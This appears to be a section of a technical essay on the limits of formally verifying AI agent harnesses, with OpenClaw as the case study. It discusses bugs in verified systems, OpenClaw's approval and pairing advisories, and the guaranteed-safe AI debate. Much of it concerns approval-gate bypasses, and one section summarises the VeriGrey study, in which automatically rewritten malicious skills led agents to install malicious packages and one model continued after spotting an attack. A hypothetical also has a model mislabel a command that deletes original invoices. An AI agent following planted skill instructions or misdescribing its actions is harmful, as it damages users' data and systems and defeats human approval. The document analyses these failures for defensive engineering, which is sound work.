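OpenClaw's TypeScript makes some of this harder than it is in C or Rust. TypeScript checks types before the program runs and then discards them. A message from WhatsApp or a language model arrives as untyped data, and it may not match its declared type unless the harness checks it. The MCP library does check, using a package called Zod, but 12 of MCPGuard's 19 findings in TypeScript were fields that should contain a web address or similar identifier but accepted malformed text. A formal model in which every such field is well formed omits behaviour that the code has.

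TypeScript runs as JavaScript, and JavaScript programs can also choose a function by name. In `handlers[message.type](message)`, the message determines which function runs. A tool that reads the code has to work out every value `message.type` can take and every function that any part of the program may have registered. If it overlooks one, it may miss a bug, and if it assumes any function could run, it may raise many false alarms. Python has the same problem, and in both languages code can replace a function while the program is running.

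JavaScript helps because code within a single thread runs without interruption until it finishes or reaches a point where it waits, marked by `await`. An engineer can use these points as the boundaries between steps in a formal model. If the harness counts the pending requests and adds a new one to memory with no `await` in between, the two actions form one step. A developer who later inserts an `await` between them creates the pairing race, even if they change nothing else. Separate processes, such as OpenClaw's command-line tool, can still interfere at any time.

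Each combination of plugins is a different program to check. Ten optional plugins allow 1,024 combinations, before counting versions and settings, and a recorded run covers only one of them. A formal model can instead assume that a plugin may do anything, as it does for the language model. For a plugin that runs inside the harness's own process, this assumption makes most guarantees false, because the plugin could start a command without going through the approval gate. The team can trust the plugin, inspect its code, or run it in a separate process with limited permissions. Only the separate process lets the team prove something about plugins that nobody has written yet.

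Outside services are even harder to check, since the team can't read their code or add logging to it. The formal model has to include assumptions about how WhatsApp or a language model's provider behaves. It is safest to assume very little, for example that a message may arrive late, twice or never. But if the assumptions are too weak, checking the model will turn up failures that the real service prevents. Assumptions based on the service's documentation may miss what the service really does. A service can also change suddenly, which makes old recordings of its behavior out of date.

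MCPGuard's tests of public servers show how much services can differ even when they share a library's flaws. All 32 servers that completed the opening exchange accepted malformed addresses in the description of the client. The tests also sent a malformed identifier in a request for data. Of the 21 servers that supported this type of request, 15 rejected the identifier, five tried to look it up, and one accepted it.

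## Failures that remain after verification

A completed proof about a harness has roughly this form:

$$\mathrm{Environment} \wedge \mathrm{Base} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Specification}.$$

A verified program meets its specification if the environment (the network, the disk and other outside systems) behaves as the team assumed and the trusted base works correctly. The trusted base consists of the compiler, the runtime (support code that a compiled program needs while it runs) and the proof checker. Strictly speaking, it includes the environment too, but the environment is treated separately here because a team can choose its compiler but not how WhatsApp's servers behave. When a verified program still does harm, either the environment did not behave as assumed, the trusted base has a fault, or the program met its specification and the specification allowed the harm. Sometimes a better specification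 would have excluded the harm. In other cases the harness could not tell the harmful action from a useful one.

### Two bug hunts in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs about how the copies stay consistent. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications.

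For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, which have no such proofs. Among 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing total bug counts because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a deliberate search is good evidence that the proofs were effective.

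The other hunt, from 2026, targeted lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved theorems about in Lean. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to fuzz the library, or run it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs in search of crashes. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on code it knew was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 executions. They found no memory fault in the verified code, but found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime and a denial-of-service fault in the code that reads ZIP archives.

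### Wrong or incomplete specifications

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that for any data $x$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x)) = x.$$

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format, so it does more than that. But the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send other data. The clean result on hostile input is therefore probably due more to Lean's type system, which prevents most memory errors, than to the theorem.

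No theorems covered the archive reader. It took a size from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking it against the file's actual length. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed it. The missing property, that a file can't contain more compressed data than its own length, is easy to state once somebody has thought of it.

IronFleet's specification had a less obvious gap. The program discards repeated requests so that each takes effect only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They had proved a consistency guarantee called linearizability, which in their understanding doesn't include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment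 to the source code to say so. A harness with the same gap could email the invoice to the accountant twice and still match its specification.

In Chapar, a test program contained an assertion that repeated the condition of the branch it was in, so the assertion could never fail.

Even with a correct specification of one layer, the next layer may also contain bugs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses bugs in programs that implement Raft, even though Raft has a checked formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results also support it.

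### False assumptions about the environment

In all 11 shim-layer bugs, the verified code relied on behavior that it didn't get. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events but deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, which can drop or duplicate packets. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that consistency is guaranteed if communication works as the proof assumes. That's true, but the guarantee doesn't cover running Chapar on an ordinary network.

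Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Most harnesses have similar code for resending messages and recovering half-written files after a crash.

The faulty interfaces typically came to only a few hundred lines, so it is practical for a team to test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It also alters the program to check whether the specification rules out the altered version, and it runs the verifier on programs that should fail. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

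OpenClaw has relied on similar assumptions. According to GitLab, some of its client apps trusted connection details in unauthenticated announcements on the local network. The security tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists another case in OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.5. The Gateway and a paired device could have different environments, and a caller could use the difference to exceed its permissions. A formal model with a single environment for both machines could not have revealed this problem.

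### Faults in the trusted base

The overflow in Lean's runtime is an arithmetic mistake. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$, and it computes this sum in 64 bits. If $n$ is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The Lean 4 runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads a whole file into them. Every version up to April 2026 had this fault, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. lean-zip's theorems remain true because they're about mathematical byte arrays, whose sizes never wrap around. The fault is in how the runtime stores those arrays in real memory, and it's separate from the soundness bug mentioned earlier.

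The archive reader passed the size in the file's header to the runtime without checking it. One check in the reader would have protected lean-zip from both faults, but the overflow would still have put other Lean programs at risk.

Verdi also had a memory problem. A function generated from verified code ran out of stack space when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

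The most alarming bug in the 2017 study was in IronFleet's build tool. If the underlying prover crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. The tool read a summary line that showed zero errors and stopped before it reached the crash message. IronFleet's bundled copy of the prover did crash on startup, because of incompatible libraries. A team can guard against such faults by regularly giving its tools a false statement and confirming that they reject it. OpenClaw's runs that are supposed to fail partly serve the same purpose.

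None of these faults was in the core of a prover. Experts examine proof checkers closely, but few people look closely at the scripts around them. The size of the trusted part also matters, and the Signal proof's roughly 26,000 trusted lines don't include the hardware.

### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some space on a laptop. The language model proposes a command $c$ and describes it as "removes temporary copies of old invoices". In fact, $c$ deletes the folder with the originals. The user reads the description and approves, and the harness issues a token $t$ and runs the command. The approval gate is now in the state

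$$A = \{(t,c)\}, \qquad U = \{t\}, \qquad E = [(t,c)].$$

The approval invariant holds because the user approved the command and the token was used once, but the invoices were still lost. The language model may have made a mistake, or text in a file may have steered it, and the proof prevents neither.

OpenClaw has had a closely related flaw. Before version 2026.5.18, the approval screen could shorten a very long command while the harness kept the full text for execution, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026). An approver might see only a harmless beginning. A specification requiring the screen to show all of $c$ would forbid this. In the invoice example, though, the screen may well have shown all of $c$, and the user simply trusted the sentence above it.

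The harness can't check in general whether the description is accurate, because accuracy depends on meaning. In simple cases, it can ensure accuracy by writing the description itself. For example, if the agent deletes files through a dedicated tool, the harness has the folder path, so it can count the files and display "Delete Documents/Invoices, 212 files". It usually can't determine the effect of an arbitrary shell command.

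The team can also limit the damage instead of judging the description. For example, it can require that every file the agent deletes stay recoverable for 30 days. This property involves only things that the harness controls, at least for deletions that go through the dedicated tool, and the team could prove it under ordinary assumptions about the disk. The user in the example would then get the invoices back. There is no equivalent safeguard for an email that has already reached the wrong person.

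### Six faults in OpenClaw

Proofs and model checks can be compared on many real faults. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts the 470 that appeared by 15 April. Of these, 121 concern the Gateway's connections, 119 concern the channels through which messages arrive, and 77 concern the rules about which commands may run. The totals partly reflect how many people were looking for faults.

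The six faults in the table have varied causes and aren't a random sample. The advisories don't cover what would have prevented the faults, so the answers in the last four columns are judgements based on short public descriptions. Somebody who knows the code might answer differently.

| Fault | Property that would exclude it | Would anyone have written it beforehand? | Would a proof about the code have exposed the fault? | Would checking a formal model have exposed it? |
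|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client without approval rights could approve commands through chat | Only someone with approval rights can cause an approval | Yes | Only if the property concerns the original requester | Only if the formal model includes the chat route |
| Pairing with one account also gave access to another | Each account admits only the people approved for it | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, with two accounts |
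| A reconnecting device could gain authority | A device has only the permissions its owner granted | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | Yes |
| The allowlist check and the machine read a command differently | The program that passes the check is the program that runs | Yes | Only with an exact description of the wrapper | No |
| A script could change after approval | The approved file contents are what runs | Yes | Yes, but only a stricter design could pass | Unlikely |
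| The screen cut off a long command | The user sees the whole command | Perhaps | Yes, if the proof covers the screen | Unlikely |

According to GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026), the chat command bypassed the permission check described earlier because it called the approval function through an internal client with full privileges. The function was correctly restricted and its immediate caller had the necessary rights, so a proof about that function alone would have succeeded. To catch the fault, the property must track the person who made the request through every intermediate call, and the proof then fails on the chat route. A formal model would expose the fault only if it included that route, and an engineer who forgot the route when writing the code could easily forget it again when writing the model.

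GitLab's *GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9* (2026) describes the pairing fault. Let $p$ be a person and $a$ an account. The flawed program can satisfy

$$\mathrm{admitted}(p) \Rightarrow \mathrm{approved}(p),$$

because somebody did approve this person, though for a different account. It violates

$$\mathrm{admitted}(p,a) \Rightarrow \mathrm{approved}(p,a).$$

With two accounts in the formal model, TLC would need only two steps to find a violation: the owner approves the person on one account, and the person then writes to the other. The hard part is thinking to include the account $a$ in the property. OpenClaw's developers also overlooked accounts in the limit on pending requests, so they might have left $a$ out of the property.

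The device fault is the best case for model checking. GitLab's *GHSA-83w9-h5wv-j9xm* classifies it as a race between a check and a later use. OffSeq's *GHSA-83w9-h5wv-j9xm* explains that a reconnecting device could change the pairing state and interfere with the decision about its permissions. The property to check is obvious, and a formal model with one device, a permission check and a reconnection would probably have been enough to expose the fault. OpenClaw's published claims cover races in pairing for strangers who send messages, but not for devices. A proof would also have exposed the fault, but proofs about concurrent code take a lot of work.

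The allowlist fault, which OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) rates as medium severity, is harder for both methods. The harness judged a command by its text, but a standard wrapper program could split the same text differently when it ran. An abstract formal model would normally represent the command as one variable, so the two readings could not differ in the model. A proof about the code would need an assumption about how the wrapper reads text, and the proof could succeed even if that assumption were false. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* attributes the whole cluster of 77 advisories to the premise that a command's text reveals what matters for security. It would probably be better to abandon this premise than to verify code that relies on it. For example, the harness could accept only a program from a short list, with its arguments supplied separately, and start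 it without a shell or wrapper.

In the script fault, the harness tied an approval to the script file for some of the programs that run scripts but not for others, according to Vulners' *GHSA-QC36-X95H-7J53*. A formal model that contains the step "tie the approval to the file" would pass the check, because the mistake was in deciding when that step applies. A proof about the code would fail on the programs that the harness didn't recognise. The developers could refuse to run scripts through unfamiliar programs, which would be provable but less convenient. They couldn't make the harness recognise every case, because no program can determine in general which files a command will execute.

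The shortened screen belongs to a larger family. In GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), the approval was tied to a tidied version of the command's text, and a different program could run from the one shown. In GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026), the harness rebuilt a command's arguments after the approval, so they could change before execution. These two, the shortened screen, the changed script and the misleading approval text discussed earlier all violate one property. For every token $t$,

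$$\mathrm{shown}(t) = \mathrm{approved}(t) = \mathrm{run}(t),$$

where each side includes the program, its arguments and the contents of any script. If the developers had written this down after the first of the five, they could have searched for every place where the three might differ. That would have been useful without any proof or model check.

Of the six failures, a routine model check would probably have found only the race condition. To find the others, someone first had to think of a second route, account, reading, kind of script or version of the text. People have to consider more of these when they prove something about the real code than when they use a formal model, because the code contains the chat route even if nobody remembers it.

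### Attacks that need no bug in the harness

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, tested whether agents follow malicious instructions. They took ten malicious skills from the archive of ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw followed the malicious instructions in only one skill with each of the three language models tested. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills automatically, using the agent's tool calls to decide which rewrites to develop further. After the rewrites, OpenClaw followed the instructions in all ten skills with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. In one case, the language model identified a likely attack but continued.

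VeriGrey had up to 20 runs for each skill, so these figures aren't success rates for a single attempt. Ten skills is also a small sample. Newer language models may resist better, but a team that wants a guarantee can't rely on that.

Eight of the ten skills tried to get a malicious package installed. The obvious property to verify is that the harness installs only packages the user has approved, and many people would have specified it beforehand. But OpenClaw doesn't guarantee this. By default it runs commands without asking, so a proof that OpenClaw matches its documentation would succeed and the attacks would still work. If an owner switched approvals on, OpenClaw would ask about the package, but an owner who wants the skill to work may well approve it. The harmful installation would then be a permitted action, which VeriGrey's tests expose but a proof or model check would not.

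VeriGrey also achieved nine of ten attack goals against Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, compared with six for a simpler testing method. The researchers had allowed all of the agent's actions in advance, so no approval step could have stopped the attacks. Three of the goals that only VeriGrey achieved involved files outside the agent's working directory. Many of Gemini CLI's tools are confined to that directory, so the boundary was clearly intended, but its command-line tool isn't confined. This part of the problem is a failure of complete mediation in the harness. Checking a formal model that included the command-line tool would produce a counterexample in one step, and an attempted proof would fail at the same place.

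One defence in these tests is easy to describe formally. Before the agent starts, the language model lists the tools it needs for the user's task, and the harness blocks all others. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1, this cut the share of attack goals that VeriGrey achieved from 69.7 to 17.4 per cent. Without an attack, the agent completed 81.7 per cent of tasks, down from 85.0. On Gemini CLI, successful attacks fell from nine to five. A proof could establish that the harness enforces the list, but attacks that use only listed tools could still succeed.

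### Guarantees about the physical world

Some researchers hope to prove much more than this. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have suggested that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for people.

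Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that such proposals claim too much. He isn't hostile to the subject. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library for testing Python programs against stated properties, and he wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio. His objections are these:

- Even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the proof easier but irrelevant.
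- A world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on working out directly what could go wrong.
- Verified software is no substitute for AI safety research. It won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and a supposedly harmless tool becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop and carries out its suggestions.

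On DNA, he says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". That's a figure of speech, but the gap is large. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell. A person has tens of trillions of cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear.

Other sceptics raise two practical problems. A prediction about a particular person or city needs detailed data about its present state, which nobody can collect. And even a perfect proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the actual machine has that design. An outsider can't check whether a chatbot on somebody else's server matches its design.

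Defenders of guaranteed-safe designs reply that this objection applies to the most ambitious version. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Comparing a sequence with a list of forbidden ones doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good reply, but the narrower guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for conservative bounds on the probability of harm, which are easier to obtain than certainty but still depend on the world model.

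Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do much of the verification work. The sceptics replied that AI would help with proofs sooner than with world models and specifications. The Signal project supports the sceptics so far, since specifications took most of the researchers' effort.

Some advocates of formal methods make a much smaller claim. They treat proofs as one of several layers of defence, useful for hardening the ordinary software that an AI system might attack or use, and don't try to verify the neural network. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, argues along these lines for formal specifications and proofs of AI-written code, and expects automation to make up for the shortage of specialists. Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly favours verified software too, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

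The objection about parameters doesn't apply to a harness, because the proof doesn't involve the language model's internals. The objection about competitiveness doesn't apply either, because the harness works with a language model rather than replacing it. Proving the approval invariant doesn't require measuring the present state of the world. The harness does need correct records when it starts, but that is a much smaller requirement.

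The objection about world models applies less strongly to a proof about a harness. Such a proof relies on assumptions about disks, networks, operating systems and messaging services, and Fonseca and colleagues showed that these assumptions can be false. But engineers built these systems and can test them far more thoroughly than anyone can test the human body. The proof also may not describe the installed program. The owner of a laptop can check by comparing the installed files with the verified ones, but can't do the same for a provider's servers.

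The sceptics' argument applies in full once a property mentions effects outside the computer. Suppose OpenClaw controls the lock on a front door. A team could prove that the harness never sends the unlock command without the owner's approval, but proving that the door stays shut would require assumptions about the lock, its radio link, its battery and anyone with a spare key.
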